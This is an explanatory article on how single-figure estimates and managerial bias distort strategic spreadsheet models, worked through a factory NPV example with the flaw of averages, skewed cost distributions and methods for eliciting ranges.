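# Single-figure estimates and management bias in strategic spreadsheet models

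## How single figures get into strategic spreadsheet models

A strategic spreadsheet model is a workbook that a company uses to estimate the financial result of a large decision before committing to it. The decision might be to build a plant, launch a product line, buy a competitor or close a site. Public bodies build similar models for roads and hospitals. Input cells hold figures that somebody supplies, such as expected sales or construction costs. Formulas combine those figures, and a result cell shows the number that usually goes to the board.

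Many inputs describe the future, so nobody knows their true values when the team builds the model. Finance staff still tend to enter a single number for each, which statisticians call a point estimate. This keeps the model quick to build and easy to read, but it leaves no record of how unsure people were. A manager who wants a project approved can also easily adjust a figure in its favor.

Take a company that is considering a factory. Its model needs seven inputs, which come from different parts of the business.

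| Input | Figure entered | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Construction cost | $52m | Engineering |
| Capacity | 100,000 units a year | Engineering |
| Demand | 100,000 units a year | Sales |
| Margin (price less the direct cost of each unit) | $200 a unit | Sales and purchasing |
| Fixed costs | $4m a year | Operations |
| Working life | 5 years | Operations |
| Discount rate | 10% | Treasury |

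The company can sell no more than it makes and no more than customers want, so the formula takes the smaller of capacity and demand, here 100,000 units. They earn $20m a year, and $16m remains after fixed costs. The $52m goes out now, however, while the $16m arrives once a year for five years, and a dollar that arrives later is worth less than a dollar in hand because the company could have earned a return on it in the meantime. At a discount rate of 10%, a dollar due in one year counts as 1/1.10, or about 91 cents. A dollar due in five years counts as 1/1.10⁵, about 62 cents. Net present value (NPV) is the sum of the discounted receipts minus the investment. In millions of dollars:

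NPV = 16/1.10 + 16/1.10² + 16/1.10³ + 16/1.10⁴ + 16/1.10⁵ − 52 = 60.65 − 52 ≈ +8.7

A positive NPV means the project earns more than the 10% the company demands, provided the inputs are right. This figure makes the factory look worth building.

The demand cell holds 100,000, but the sales staff do not know that customers will want 100,000 units. If asked, they could describe a range of possible levels, some more likely than others. A probability distribution sets out the possible outcomes and their probabilities, and there is more than one way to reduce it to a single number. Suppose a warehouse has a 40% chance of costing $10m, a 30% chance of costing $11m, a 20% chance of costing $12m and a 10% chance of costing $16m. The mode, or most likely value, is $10m. The median, the value at which the running total of probability passes one half, is $11m. The mean, or expected value, weights every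 outcome by its probability and comes to $11.3m. A manager who honestly enters the most likely cost is therefore entering a figure that the warehouse has a 60% chance of exceeding.

### Best guesses and convenient ones

Jennings (2008), in *Issues in Strategic Decision Modelling*, briefly described how single figures reach the input cells. Jennings, who worked at the accounting firm BDO Stoy Hayward in London, offered no data and cited nothing later than 2002, so the description is a practitioner's judgement. According to Jennings, finance professionals typically use most likely values as inputs. Jennings added that the managers who supply these values often disagree, sometimes flatly, and that a manager will often give a personal best guess while believing that the truth lies in a range.

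With each of these habits, the board loses information. If the head of sales expects demand of 100,000 units and the head of operations expects 80,000, the factory's NPV is +$8.7m on one view and −$6.5m on the other. The demand cell holds only one forecast, so the board cannot see that the two managers disagreed. Jennings outlined a similar case, in which the finance director of a multinational had to plan the closure, relocation and construction of sites over three years. The finance team were all competent modellers, but they estimated the costs and benefits of their top three options in such aggregate terms that nobody could test the assumptions much. The directors had to choose between three separate views of what might happen.

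Jennings also warned that some figures may be wrong on purpose, citing Panko and Halverson (1996). Their paper, *Spreadsheets on trial*, reviewed the experiments, field audits and surveys then available on spreadsheet risk. They observed that developers "may even include deliberately incorrect data", or figures from dubious estimates that help their case, and that people naturally prefer assumptions that fit what they expect and want. Panko (2008), in *Revisiting the Panko-Halverson Taxonomy of Spreadsheet Errors*, noted that the Panko-Halverson classification of errors was not widely available in its original form and that most people who use it rely on other authors' summaries. The remark about deliberate data has also reached later readers through other authors. Jennings quoted it without attaching any frequency to it, as did Banks and Monday (2008) in *Interpretation as a factor in understanding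 flawed spreadsheets*, so it serves as a warning but is not evidence of how often managers slant their inputs.

Banks and Monday, who taught spreadsheet modelling at the University of South Australia, argued that developers should regard a spreadsheet's output as "justified personal belief". They drew on the management scholars Takeuchi and Nonaka, who define knowledge as a process of justifying personal belief toward the truth. Jennings adopted the phrase and added that it applies even after a team has used advanced modelling techniques.

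In a classroom exercise, Banks and Monday gave 100 groups of students the same information about five industrial machines and asked each group to build a spreadsheet that would help managers choose one. Thirty-eight groups recommended machine A, fourteen recommended machine B and sixteen recommended each of the other three. The workbooks contained few technical errors; the groups had mostly interpreted the data differently. The participants were students rather than finance directors, and the exercise had no correct answer. Still, the spread suggests that competent people can build workbooks from the same information and reach different recommendations.

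Their paper also makes the distinction between honest and slanted figures less clear. Banks and Monday cited the sociologist Erving Goffman, who observed that a performer can be taken in by his own act, and applied this to in-house experts whose colleagues see only the polished version of their reasoning. A sponsor (the manager or unit that proposes a project) who has argued for a factory for two years may sincerely believe the estimate of 100,000 units. The same number can come from optimism bias, an honest tendency to expect better results than occur, or from deliberate bias, the choice of inputs because they support a preferred answer.

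### Formula errors, hidden uncertainty and slanted inputs

Research on spreadsheets has concentrated on formula errors. Panko and Halverson divided errors that make the final result wrong into mechanical errors, such as typing a wrong number or pointing to a wrong cell; logic errors, where the builder chooses the wrong method or writes the wrong formula for it; and omissions. Omissions are hard to catch. In a 1984 study by Carl Martin Allwood, reported by Panko, students solving mathematical problems spontaneously noticed 83% of their slips in execution but none of the steps they had skipped. In the factory model, a formula that leaves out the fixed costs would raise NPV from +$8.7m to +$23.8m. A reviewer can find that mistake by reading the formulas, because there is a correct version to compare them with.

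When the head of sales gives an honest best guess of 100,000 and the analyst enters it, every formula still calculates correctly, but the uncertainty is hidden because the model omits the other possible sales figures and their probabilities. Grossman (2008) treats this as a modelling choice in *Accuracy in Spreadsheet Modelling Systems*, noting that modellers should in principle enter probabilistic forecasts, such as those of sales or interest rates, as distributions, but often introduce inaccuracy by using point estimates to avoid the extra analysis.

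A slanted input also leaves the formulas intact. Suppose the sponsor privately thinks demand will most likely be 90,000 units, which would give an NPV of about +$1.1m on a $52m outlay. The sponsor enters 100,000 instead because an NPV of $1.1m would not impress the board. Nobody inspecting the workbook could tell this figure from an honest estimate of 100,000.

Panko and Halverson's framework listed assumptions as a research issue separate from actual errors. Grossman went further and located inaccuracy in three places: the inputs, the model's simplified picture of the business, and the spreadsheet that implements it. Grossman warned that perfecting the spreadsheet can end in "exact computation of low-quality, inaccurate outputs". A common way to check a client's model is to build a second version, run the client's data through it and compare the results, as Grossman described the firm Operis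 doing. This exposes mistakes in the client's formulas but not a doubtful demand forecast, since both versions use the same forecast.

Grossman suspected that users judge a model mainly by whether its result is close to what they expected, and investigate only when it is not. He named this habit expectation bias. His evidence was informal, drawn from classroom observation and conversations with people who had built or supervised models in banking and consulting. If he was right, colleagues are least likely to question the result when a sponsor has adjusted demand until the NPV looks right.

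Builders often type a single figure straight into a formula instead of in an input cell. Panko called this the most common of the errors that leave the current result correct. It causes problems later, when somebody wants to see how the result changes with that assumption and cannot find it, or changes it in one place and misses it in another. Panko cited a 1997 experiment by Teo and Tan in which students who did this made more mistakes when they later changed their assumptions.

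Grossman made a reasonable defence of the point estimate. Many models only need to show whether a return is well below, near or well above the hurdle rate, the minimum return a company demands, and rough inputs are enough for that. A project that would be profitable at any level of demand its critics consider possible does not need a probability distribution. The factory is different because two colleagues' estimates differ by 20,000 units, which is enough to change the sign of its NPV.

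### What the record of spreadsheet failures contains

If point estimates do much damage, it might show up in records of spreadsheet disasters. The European Spreadsheet Risks Interest Group, an association of researchers and practitioners, has kept a public list of "horror stories" for two decades. In *Anatomy of a Spreadsheet Failure*, Thorne and Collins (2026) cleaned and extended the list and sorted 121 incidents from 1995 to 2026 into twelve categories. ChatGPT proposed the first groupings, and Thorne and Collins then reviewed the cases by hand.

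Of the 121 cases, 71 involve formula and logic errors (35), data entry (19) or mistakes in moving or rearranging data (17). Another 12 involve hidden or embedded data, where a file discloses more than its sender intended. The typical calculation failure resembles the one at Norway's sovereign wealth fund, which lost about $92m because someone entered one date incorrectly. Afterwards, people could identify the cell and say what it should have contained.

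Nobody can do that with a demand forecast. The classification's definition of formula and logic error mentions mistaken assumptions in passing, but no category covers an honest estimate that left out a wide range of possible values, or an estimate chosen to win approval. The six cases classified as deliberate manipulation and fraud involve falsified records, as when the trader John Rusnak hid $691m of losses at the American bank Allfirst. A sponsor who raises a forecast slightly has not falsified a record, because the sales have not happened yet.

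Thorne and Collins acknowledged that the archive also lacks quiet errors, near-misses caught in time, and disasters that nobody traced to a spreadsheet. A factory that sells 70,000 units instead of 100,000 would very probably fall into the last group, because the company would have a more obvious explanation. Graham (2022), in *Presidential Address*, surveyed chief financial officers, mostly in the United States, in 2019 and 2020 about why revenue had differed from forecast. The survey found that 62% blamed the market when revenue fell short, while 64% credited their own firm when it beat the forecast. The lack of cases about point estimates in the archive is therefore not evidence that they are harmless.

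### How common single-figure planning is now

Graham's surveys give the best view of what companies base large decisions on. Among companies with revenue above $1bn, 77% always or almost always use NPV when choosing projects or acquisitions, against 40% of smaller ones. Companies plan with three scenarios on average, usually a downside, a base case and an upside, but most build their key budgets and cash flow forecasts on a single scenario, the base case. This is the "most likely" outcome, which, as Graham pointed out, is not necessarily the expected value. Companies tend to work out the other two in less detail, using the downside for contingency plans and the upside to motivate employees.

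Graham also found that companies often use NPV to justify a decision they have reached by other means, and in such cases one would expect the inputs to be adjusted to support that decision.

Surveys of planning departments suggest the same, though they measure tools and habits, not the contents of input cells. In FP&A Trends' *From Ambition to Execution* (2025), a survey of 459 finance professionals, 45% relied mainly on spreadsheets for planning, down from 60% in 2022, and 19% could not run scenarios at all. The Association for Financial Professionals (AFP), a US professional society, surveyed 332 practitioners in August and September 2025. Only 38% used structured scenario planning, which AFP (2026) distinguished from changing one variable while holding the others constant. Michael Coveney, head of research at FP&A Trends, said in OneStream's recorded webinar *2026 FP&A trends* (2026) that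 spreadsheets were still the most common planning tool, though their use was slowly declining. OneStream sells planning software and sponsored the 2026 survey, so it benefits when finance departments look badly equipped.

Managers are confident in their forecasts only over short horizons. In 2018 American finance chiefs told Graham's team that only the first two years of their plans were reliable, and recalled that the horizon had been about three years in 2013. Planning departments report even shorter horizons, though they have budgets and routine forecasts in mind more than factories. *The Readiness Gap* (Chatterjee, 2026) found that 44% of the 475 respondents to the 2026 FP&A Trends survey could plan with high confidence no more than three months ahead, and that the share confident beyond six months had fallen from 39% to 29% in a year.

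Companies protect themselves to some extent by setting hurdle rates above their cost of capital. In Graham's 2019 data, the hurdle rate averaged 15% and the cost of capital 9%, and Graham suggested that the gap may be there to absorb bad surprises. At 15%, the factory's NPV falls to +$1.6m. But a higher rate reduces every project's later receipts by the same formula, whether the forecast was careful or hopeful, and it does not change the demand figure. At the original 10%, more than half of the factory's discounted receipts ($32.9m of $60.7m) come from years three to five, which are beyond the horizon that finance chiefs call reliable. The model nevertheless treats the fifth year's 100,000 units as no less certain than the first year's figure.

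## Working out what a single figure conceals

Before asking for a more elaborate model, anyone relying on the factory's NPV of +$8.7m can check what each input stands for, whether average inputs give the average result, and how far the result could vary. These checks need only arithmetic and rough probabilities from the people who supplied the inputs.

### What each figure stands for

The construction cost cell contains $52m, but the engineer who supplied that figure could have meant several things by it. For the warehouse, an honest estimator could enter the mode, the median or the mean, but also a target or a promise:

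| What the estimator means | Question the figure answers | Warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| Mode | Which cost is the most probable? | $10m |
| Median | At which cost does the running total of probability pass one half? | $11m |
| Mean | What would many such warehouses cost on average? | $11.3m |
| Target | What should the project team aim for? | Whatever management chooses, perhaps $9.5m |
| Promise | What cost can the team be fairly sure of keeping to? | $12m, with a 90% chance |

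Many people who supply estimates have not decided what their figure means. In *Communication of software cost estimates*, Jørgensen reported on 423 software developers in Romania, Ukraine and Poland who estimated the work in four tasks and then chose the description closest to what they had meant. About 37% had given the hours they would need if they met no major problems, 27% the most likely hours, 9% a figure they were unlikely to exceed and 5% the median. The other 22% could not say or meant something else. Answers varied widely within single companies.

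Jørgensen also studied 42 software companies that each estimated the hours needed for two projects. For the more complex project, 36% of them put the chance of exceeding their own estimate above 80%. A client would have had little warning of this, because only six of the 42 had described their estimates clearly enough for Jørgensen to tell what they meant. Some of the developers may have picked a description of their estimate without having had one in mind. Estimates of benefits seem to be no clearer. In the slides for *The world is probabilistic and skewed*, Jørgensen reported analysing more than 100 cost-benefit plans for Norwegian IT projects and finding that none explained what its estimates of benefits or profit meant.

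The statistician Tilmann Gneiting argued in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (2009) that it is not meaningful to ask for a point forecast without saying which quantity it should estimate or how it will be graded, because the best answer depends on the measure. If the company grades its warehouse estimators by their average squared miss, the best figure to report is the mean, $11.3m. If it uses the average absolute miss, the best figure is the median, $11m, and if it rewards only exact hits, the mode, $10m. A company can avoid the problem by naming the quantity it wants or announcing the measure in advance.

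People asked for a single figure seem to report the mode when they aren't told whether to give the mean, median or mode. Dimitriadis, Patton and Schmidt (2019), in *Testing Forecast Rationality for Measures of Central Tendency*, examined nearly 4,000 answers to a Federal Reserve Bank of New York survey that asks people what they expect to earn in four months' time. They compared these answers with what the respondents went on to earn. If the answers had been sound forecasts of the mean, the errors would have averaged zero and been unrelated to anything the respondents already knew. The answers failed that test and a similar one for the median, but they passed as forecasts of the mode, the most likely income. Forecasts of US economic growth by Federal Reserve staff, who rely on econometric models, were consistent with forecasts of the mean.

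The result comes from people guessing their own pay, not sales managers guessing demand, but it suggests that a corporate model may well mix means and modes. For example, Treasury's interest rate could be a mean from a statistical model and the construction cost a mode from an engineer's judgement.

### Why most likely values do not add up

The mixture does harm as soon as a model adds figures together. PetroWiki's *Problems with deterministic models*, an article in the online encyclopedia of the Society of Petroleum Engineers, reproduces an example that J. A. Murtha published in 1997. A project has ten cost items, each with a low value of 100, a most likely value of 200 and a high value of 350. The probability rises in a straight line from the low value to the most likely one and then falls in a straight line to the high value, which makes a triangular distribution. Because each item can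 overrun by 150 but underrun by only 100, the distribution is skewed, and its mean lies above its mode:

Mean of one item = (100 + 200 + 350) / 3 = 216.7

Each item has a 60% chance of costing more than its most likely value of 200. The ten most likely values add up to 2,000, while the ten means add up to 2,167. If the items vary independently, some overruns and underruns cancel, and the total has a standard deviation (a measure of its typical distance from the mean) of about 165. The estimate of 2,000 is therefore about one standard deviation below the mean, and the project has about an 85% chance of costing more. With 100 such items, the chance of exceeding the sum of the most likely values is above 99%.

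PetroWiki adds that the effect weakens when the items tend to rise and fall together, as they would if one contractor's wage bill affected them all. If all ten move in lockstep, the chance of exceeding 2,000 falls to 60%, the same as for a single item. Correlation doesn't change the mean total of 2,167, so the estimate is still 167 too low on average.

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, gives a more realistic example in *Cost Risk Analysis Data and Methods*. An agency is buying 32 drones, and the most likely costs of seven elements, from the airframe to final testing, add up to $77m for each drone and $2.47bn for the fleet. GAO simulated the total using a low, a most likely and a high cost for each element, and found only about a 15% chance that the fleet would cost $2.47bn or less. The agency would need $2.61bn for an even chance of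 staying within budget and $2.79bn for an 80% chance. Most of the extra cost comes from software, which will most likely cost $35.5m a drone but could cost as little as $32.3m or as much as $52.5m. If each element's cost follows a triangular distribution, software accounts for nearly nine-tenths of the difference between the sum of the most likely costs and the sum of the means.

The same mistake can occur with events that either happen or do not. PetroWiki describes an oil company that was valuing a large field for a court case. Five development programs each depended on a pilot project with a 65% to 80% chance of success. Since every pilot was more likely to succeed than fail, the single-figure model included all five programs. If the pilots are independent and each has a 75% chance of success, the chance that all five succeed is 0.75⁵, or about 24%. When the company simulated the pilots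 along with the other uncertainties, the field had only about a 5% chance of being worth as much as the single-figure model had estimated.

Adding up estimates that engineers have each padded to be safe produces the opposite error. The total covers the unlikely event that every item overruns at once, and PetroWiki warns that the company then sets aside more than it needs.

For the factory, the analyst can go back to the two people whose figures matter most and ask what else might happen. Engineering replies that construction has a 20% chance of costing $46m, a 50% chance of costing $52m and a 30% chance of costing $64m. The $52m in the model is therefore the mode, and also the median, but the mean is higher:

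Mean cost = 0.20 × 46 + 0.50 × 52 + 0.30 × 64 = 9.2 + 26.0 + 19.2 = $54.4m

The sales staff reply that yearly demand has a 25% chance of being 60,000 units, a 50% chance of being 100,000 and a 25% chance of being 140,000, and that it will stay at the same level for all five years. This distribution is symmetrical, so its mode, median and mean are all 100,000. By this check, the cost figure is $2.4m too low and the demand figure is correct, but the demand figure distorts the result more.

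### Whether average inputs give the average result

*The Flaw of Averages* (Savage, 2000), a newspaper article, describes a product manager who expects annual demand for a new microchip to be between 50,000 and 150,000 units. The boss replies, "Give me a number to take to my production people", and the manager gives the average, 100,000. The boss enters this in a spreadsheet with the cost of a plant that can make 100,000 chips, and reports the resulting $10m to the board as the average profit to expect. Profit would fall below $10m if demand were weak, but it could not rise above $10m if demand were strong, because the plant would already be full. The $10m is therefore the maximum profit, and the average must be lower.

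Sam Savage, then at Stanford University, called this error the flaw of averages. Mathematicians know the underlying result as Jensen's inequality. In words, the average result of a formula generally differs from the result of putting average inputs into the formula. In symbols, let X be an uncertain input, f the formula and E the average over all outcomes, weighted by probability:

- If f is concave, so that its graph flattens or bends downward as X rises, E[f(X)] ≤ f(E[X]).
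- If f is convex, so that its graph bends upward, E[f(X)] ≥ f(E[X]).
- If f is a straight line, the two sides are equal.

Richard de Neufville, who teaches engineering systems at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, illustrates the convex case in a recorded lecture. Let f(x) = x² + 2, where x is equally likely to be 1, 2 or 3. The average of x is 2, and f(2) = 6. But the three possible results are 3, 6 and 11, which average 6⅔.

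The factory's sales formula is concave, because sales rise with demand up to 100,000 units and then stay flat. At 10%, five yearly payments of $1 are worth $3.79 today, so the analyst can work out each case by multiplying the yearly cash by 3.79 and subtracting $52m:

| Demand | Probability | Units sold | Cash a year after fixed costs | NPV at a cost of $52m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 | 25% | 60,000 | $8m | −$21.7m |
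| 100,000 | 50% | 100,000 | $16m | +$8.7m |
| 140,000 | 25% | 100,000 | $16m | +$8.7m |

Expected NPV = 0.25 × (−21.7) + 0.50 × 8.7 + 0.25 × 8.7 ≈ +$1.1m

The capacity limit alone removes $7.6m of the $8.7m. If the factory could make 140,000 units at no extra cost, high demand would give an NPV of +$39.0m, the good and bad cases would balance, and the average would return to +$8.7m. The average demand of 100,000 was correct, but the model should have used average sales, which are only 90,000.

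The construction cost is simpler, because the formula merely subtracts it. The analyst can replace $52m with the mean of $54.4m:

Expected NPV = 1.1 − 2.4 ≈ −$1.3m

With these probabilities, a project that looked $8.7m better than the company's 10% requirement falls $1.3m short of it on average. No formula contained an error and nobody slanted a figure. The probabilities are also judgements, and if the sales staff have made their range too narrow, the average is even lower.

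De Neufville points out that the error can also put alternatives in the wrong order. Suppose the company could instead outsource production, with no investment, and keep $20 on each unit. At demand of 100,000 units it would earn $2m a year, an NPV of +$7.6m. The single-figure model ranks the factory first, at +$8.7m. But when demand varies, the factory's average NPV falls to −$1.3m, while the average for outsourcing stays at +$7.6m because, without a volume limit, high and low demand balance out.

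#### Stock, deadlines and working life

A formula can also penalise departures from the average in both directions. Savage's book, *The Flaw of Averages* (2009), describes a company that stocks a perishable antibiotic and sells five cartons a month on average. Each unsold carton costs $50 in spoilage, and each carton it is short costs $150 in air freight. If the company stocks five cartons and sells five, it pays nothing, so the boss budgets for a cost of zero. But any other level of demand costs money, so the average cost is above zero. Suppose demand has the probabilities below.

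| Demand (cartons) | Probability | Cost with 5 in stock | Cost with 6 in stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10% | $100 | $150 |
| 4 | 20% | $50 | $100 |
| 5 | 40% | $0 | $50 |
| 6 | 20% | $150 | $0 |
| 7 | 10% | $300 | $150 |
| Average | | $80 | $70 |

Stocking five costs an average of $80 a month. Stocking six is cheaper, because running short costs three times as much as having a carton left over. The single figure has therefore led the boss to both the wrong budget and the wrong amount of stock. In *The DNA of Supply Chains*, a later chapter of the book, Savage writes that when he falsely tells classes of students and executives that the average cost is zero, nearly all of them nod.

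Deadlines behave similarly when tasks run in parallel, because the slowest task sets the finish date. Savage imagines a software project with ten independent subroutines, each taking six months on average. If each has an even chance of finishing within six months, the chance that all ten do is (½)¹⁰, or one in 1,024. In *Merge Bias and Schedule Underestimation*, GAO applies the same arithmetic to construction. If a milestone depends on two test paths that each have a 60% chance of finishing on time, it has only a 36% chance of being met on time. A third such path reduces that to 22%. GAO also cites the third National Security Cutter, a US Coast Guard ship. One of its delivery milestones depended on 57 preceding activities, but a program review had identified only one risk.

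The factory cannot start production until both the building and the machinery are ready. If each has a 60% chance of being ready by the planned date, and their delays are independent, the factory has a 36% chance of opening on time. The chance is somewhat higher if the same problems would delay both. Delaying all five years of receipts by one year would by itself cut the original NPV from +$8.7m to +$3.1m.

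Using a single figure for the factory's working life also causes error, because later cash flows are discounted more heavily. Suppose the factory is equally likely to last three years or seven, so that the average is still five. Gaining years six and seven adds less present value than losing years four and five removes, so expected NPV at the original inputs falls from +$8.7m to +$6.8m. Unlike the capacity limit, this effect is easy to miss because no cell in the model calculates a maximum or minimum.

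#### When the error favors the project

Savage (2009) acknowledged in *The Flaw of Averages* that average inputs sometimes lead to an underestimate. His occasional summary of the flaw, that everything is behind schedule, beyond budget and below projection, therefore goes too far. A review in The Objective Standard recounts the book's example of a reservoir that holds one million units of natural gas, which cost $9.50 each to pump and sell. At an average price of $10 the reservoir appears to be worth $500,000, but it is worth more because the owner does not have to pump when the price is below $9.50. If the price is equally likely to be $8 or $12, the owner earns nothing at $8 and $2.5m at $12, an average of $1.25m.

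The right to hold back is a real option, which is a right, but not an obligation, to delay, expand, change or stop a project. The right to close the factory once it is built adds little value. Even at 60,000 units the factory would earn $8m a year, so closing it would only add to the loss.

#### When average inputs are safe

Adding or subtracting means gives the correct mean, even if the inputs are correlated. In Savage's example, a chief executive receives budget requests from ten divisions, each of which needs $1m on average. Adding the ten averages gives the correct average total of $10m because, as Savage puts it, "summing is a straight line calculation". But if each division asks for $1.2m to be safe, the total is $12m, far more than the ten are likely to need together.

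Multiplication works if the inputs are means and do not move together. For two inputs X and Y:

E[XY] = E[X] × E[Y] + Cov(X, Y)

The covariance, Cov(X, Y), is positive when X and Y tend to rise together, negative when one tends to rise as the other falls, and zero when they are independent. Savage suspects that the American restaurant chain Red Lobster overlooked this term in 2003, when it offered unlimited crab at a fixed price. Customers ate more than management expected, and the promotion may have pushed up the wholesale price of crab. If so, helpings and cost per helping would have risen together, and the restaurant's average crab bill would have exceeded the average number of helpings multiplied by the average cost per helping.

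In the factory model, earnings before fixed costs are sales multiplied by the margin. Suppose the margin is $170 when demand is 60,000, because competitors cut their prices, and $210 otherwise. The average margin is still $200. Average yearly earnings before fixed costs rise slightly, from $18.0m to $18.3m, because the company earns a higher margin when it sells more. But the NPV in the weak-demand case falls from −$21.7m to −$28.5m. An analyst who looked only at average earnings would see the link between margin and demand as an improvement.

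### What spread is missing

Even a correct average leaves out how far the result might stray from it. Savage calls this the weak form of the flaw of averages; the strong form is Jensen's inequality. He traces the idea to the economist Harry Markowitz, whose portfolio theory of the early 1950s held that investors need to know an investment's risk as well as its average return.

If the construction cost stays at $52m, the factory's expected NPV is +$1.1m. If the company could instead license its design to a competitor for a guaranteed sum worth $1.1m today, the two options would have the same expected value, but the factory would carry a 75% chance of gaining $8.7m and a 25% chance of losing $21.7m. A large company with many unrelated projects might reasonably be indifferent between them. A small company that would breach the terms of its bank loan after a $21.7m loss should license the design.

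The two projects also differ in whether the company should do more research before deciding. A market study that reliably predicted weak demand would let the company avoid a 25% chance of losing $21.7m, so it would be worth up to $5.4m. The company has nothing comparable to learn about the licence. A board that sees only +$1.1m for each project has no reason to commission the study.

The spread also depends on how long a bad outcome lasts. The sales staff said that whichever level of demand occurs will last for five years. If demand instead varied independently from year to year with the same probabilities, the expected NPV would still be +$1.1m, but the chance of weak demand in all five years would fall from one in four to about one in 1,000. The input cell contains 100,000 in both cases, so the analyst has to ask the sales staff which one applies.

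Adding engineering's range for the construction cost gives the factory possible NPVs from −$33.7m, with weak demand and a $64m building, to +$14.7m. The factory has only a 15% chance of beating the result of +$8.7m, since that requires both adequate demand and the cheapest building. PetroWiki similarly warns that a company using a single-figure model may discover only afterwards that the odds against beating its "most likely" case were 7 to 2.

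In 1994 Orange County, California, went bankrupt after its investment fund had borrowed heavily on the expectation that interest rates would stay low or fall. In *The Flaw of Averages* (*Harvard Business Review*, 2002), Savage argued that the recorded variation in interest rates pointed to a 5% chance of losing $1bn or more, and that officials could have seen this had they considered more than one scenario. The relevant scenario is easier to identify after the loss. Still, even an accurate average return cannot show a 5% chance of losing $1bn or more.

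### How spreadsheet users handle uncertainty

If three simple arithmetic checks can reveal this much, why do the results so rarely reach the people who decide? In *Somewhere Around That Number*, Borghouts, Gordon and colleagues (2019) studied how people deal with uncertain figures in their own workbooks. The researchers, most of them at Microsoft Research in Cambridge, interviewed 11 men for about an hour each. The men were aged 26 to 72 and worked in finance, construction, IT consulting, oil and gas, business administration and academic research. They brought spreadsheets from their work and explained how they had built them. The researchers recorded the sessions and sorted the transcripts into themes.

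All 11 had considered several possible values for their uncertain inputs, but a cell accepts only one. Some typed different values into the same cell and watched the result change, and three kept track of the results in their heads or on paper. Others laid out scenarios side by side, usually a best and a worst case, often without probabilities. Five colored their cells to show which figures were uncertain or how uncertain they were. Only three, a model developer and two academic researchers, entered distributions. An oil and gas risk manager said that the final value would be somewhere around his figure but that he could not yet put a range on it.

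Participants explored alternatives while analysing, then chose fixed values to present to senior managers or clients, so the uncertainty tended to disappear before the decision. An accountant at a bank said, "The more senior you are, the more you want an answer", and added that people disliked the ambiguity of uncertain financial forecasts. A model developer who presented climate predictions to policymakers, by contrast, thought showing the uncertainty was the only honest course. Several participants believed that winning the audience's trust mattered more than being accurate.

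Eleven interviews cannot show how common any of these habits are. The researchers invited people whose spreadsheets contained uncertain data, so the participants were probably more alert to the problem than most. The researchers also did not examine whether these habits led anyone to make a worse decision. Still, the study suggests that analysts often know more about the range than the board hears. If so, part of the remedy for the factory is to ask the sales staff, who already have a view about 60,000 and 140,000 units.

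Public bodies also publish little about the uncertainty in their models. The National Audit Office's *Financial modelling in government* (2022) reports a search for public information on 75 models that four British departments had classed as critical to their business. The search found nothing on 45 of them. Departments had published assumptions for 14 models, scenarios for seven, and details of uncertainties for four. They may have analysed uncertainty internally, but a citizen who relies on what they publish is in much the same position as a board member who receives only the final NPV.

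### The case for a single figure

The bosses in Savage's stories have a point. An engineer cannot build a plant with a capacity of between 50,000 and 150,000 units, and a treasurer has to borrow a definite sum. Some of the analysts Borghouts and colleagues interviewed saw it as part of their job to reduce a complicated analysis to a simple choice. One said that if he brought clients eight options, they would tell him "that's your job to filter that". Another, who built policy models, thought the mean was the best representation of a very uncertain world.

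Single figures also make proposals easier to compare. Manski (2014) noted that the US Congressional Budget Act of 1974 has come to mean that the Congressional Budget Office must provide a point prediction of each bill's effect on the budget. Legislators can compare these predictions more easily than they could compare distributions. Manski nonetheless favored publishing the uncertainty behind official figures, because people make worse decisions when they take such figures as exact.

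A single figure also makes it easier to hold a sponsor accountable. If the sponsor of the factory commits to $54.4m, the company can later say whether the project overran, whereas almost any outcome would count as success against a range of $46m to $64m. GAO accepted this argument in its 1978 report *A Range of Cost Measuring Risk and Uncertainty in Major Programs*. It called the single-point estimates that agencies gave Congress "highly misleading" and recommended a range of probable costs, but it kept the point estimate as the budget figure alongside the range.

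These are good reasons to commit to one number, but not to choose the most likely number over any other. An expected NPV of −$1.3m is as short and as easy to compare as +$8.7m, and it accounts for the capacity limit and the skewed cost. According to Jørgensen's slides, a point estimate is fine as long as the estimator says where it lies in the distribution. For the factory, that means writing "most likely cost; 30% chance of $64m" beside the $52m. Without such a note, the case for comparability is weak, because a board may be ranking one sponsor's mean against another's best case.

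## Asking for ranges and testing whether they are wide enough

A note such as "30% chance of $64m" helps the board only if the engineer's 30% is about right. Estimates of demand also need to be about right. At a construction cost of $52m, the factory's expected NPV is +$1.1m using the sales staff's three demand cases of 60,000, 100,000 and 140,000 units. If they had put the outer cases at 50,000 and 150,000, average demand would still have been 100,000, but the expected NPV would have been −$0.8m because the factory could not make the extra units in the good case. Anyone who replaces a best guess with a range therefore has to ask for it carefully, and then find out whether such ranges tend to be wide enough.

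### From a best guess to a range

The analyst and the head of sales begin by defining the quantity. "Demand" could mean orders or deliveries, in the first year or on average, at the planned price or at a discount. They might choose "the average number of units a year that customers would order over the first five years, at the planned price, whether or not the factory could make them". Without the last clause, a manager who knows the factory's capacity might give no figure above 100,000, and the company could not work out what a larger factory would earn. A definition is good enough if two people who later saw the order book would agree on the figure.

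Someone who has just estimated demand at 100,000 tends to stay close to that figure, so the analyst then asks about the extremes. The analyst asks for a low level that demand has only a 1-in-10 chance of falling below and a high level that it has only a 1-in-10 chance of exceeding.

The analyst then asks the head of sales why the true figure could fall outside the range. The analyst might say, "It is year three and orders are running at 45,000. What happened?" The head of sales may remember that the largest customer is testing a rival's product. After a similar question about 160,000 units, the head of sales can move either end of the range.

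They set the three figures for the model only after that. The low and high figures are the 10th and 90th percentiles, and the middle one is the median. To test the low figure, the head of sales can choose between winning a prize if demand falls below 60,000 and winning the same prize if a ball drawn from a bag of one red and nine white is red. Someone who prefers to bet on demand thinks the chance of it falling below 60,000 is above 10%, so the low figure should be lower. Decision analysts often turn three such percentiles into cases with probabilities of 25%, 50% and 25%. If the answers are 60,000, 100,000 and 140,000, this gives the sales staff's original cases.

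Some of these steps have more support than others. *A simple remedy for overprecision in judgment* (Haran, Moore and Morewedge, 2010) describes a 1980 experiment by Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff in which people chose between two answers to a question. They became less confident when they first had to consider evidence against their choice. Asking about each end of a range separately seems to help less. *Overconfidence in interval estimates* (Soll and Klayman, 2004) reports that people's ranges for facts such as the year of the first hot-air balloon flight were sometimes only 40% as wide as they needed to be, and that separate questions about the low and high ends improved them only modestly. Asking about the ends before the middle takes no extra work, but none of these experiments isolated its effect.

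### How the form of the question changes the range

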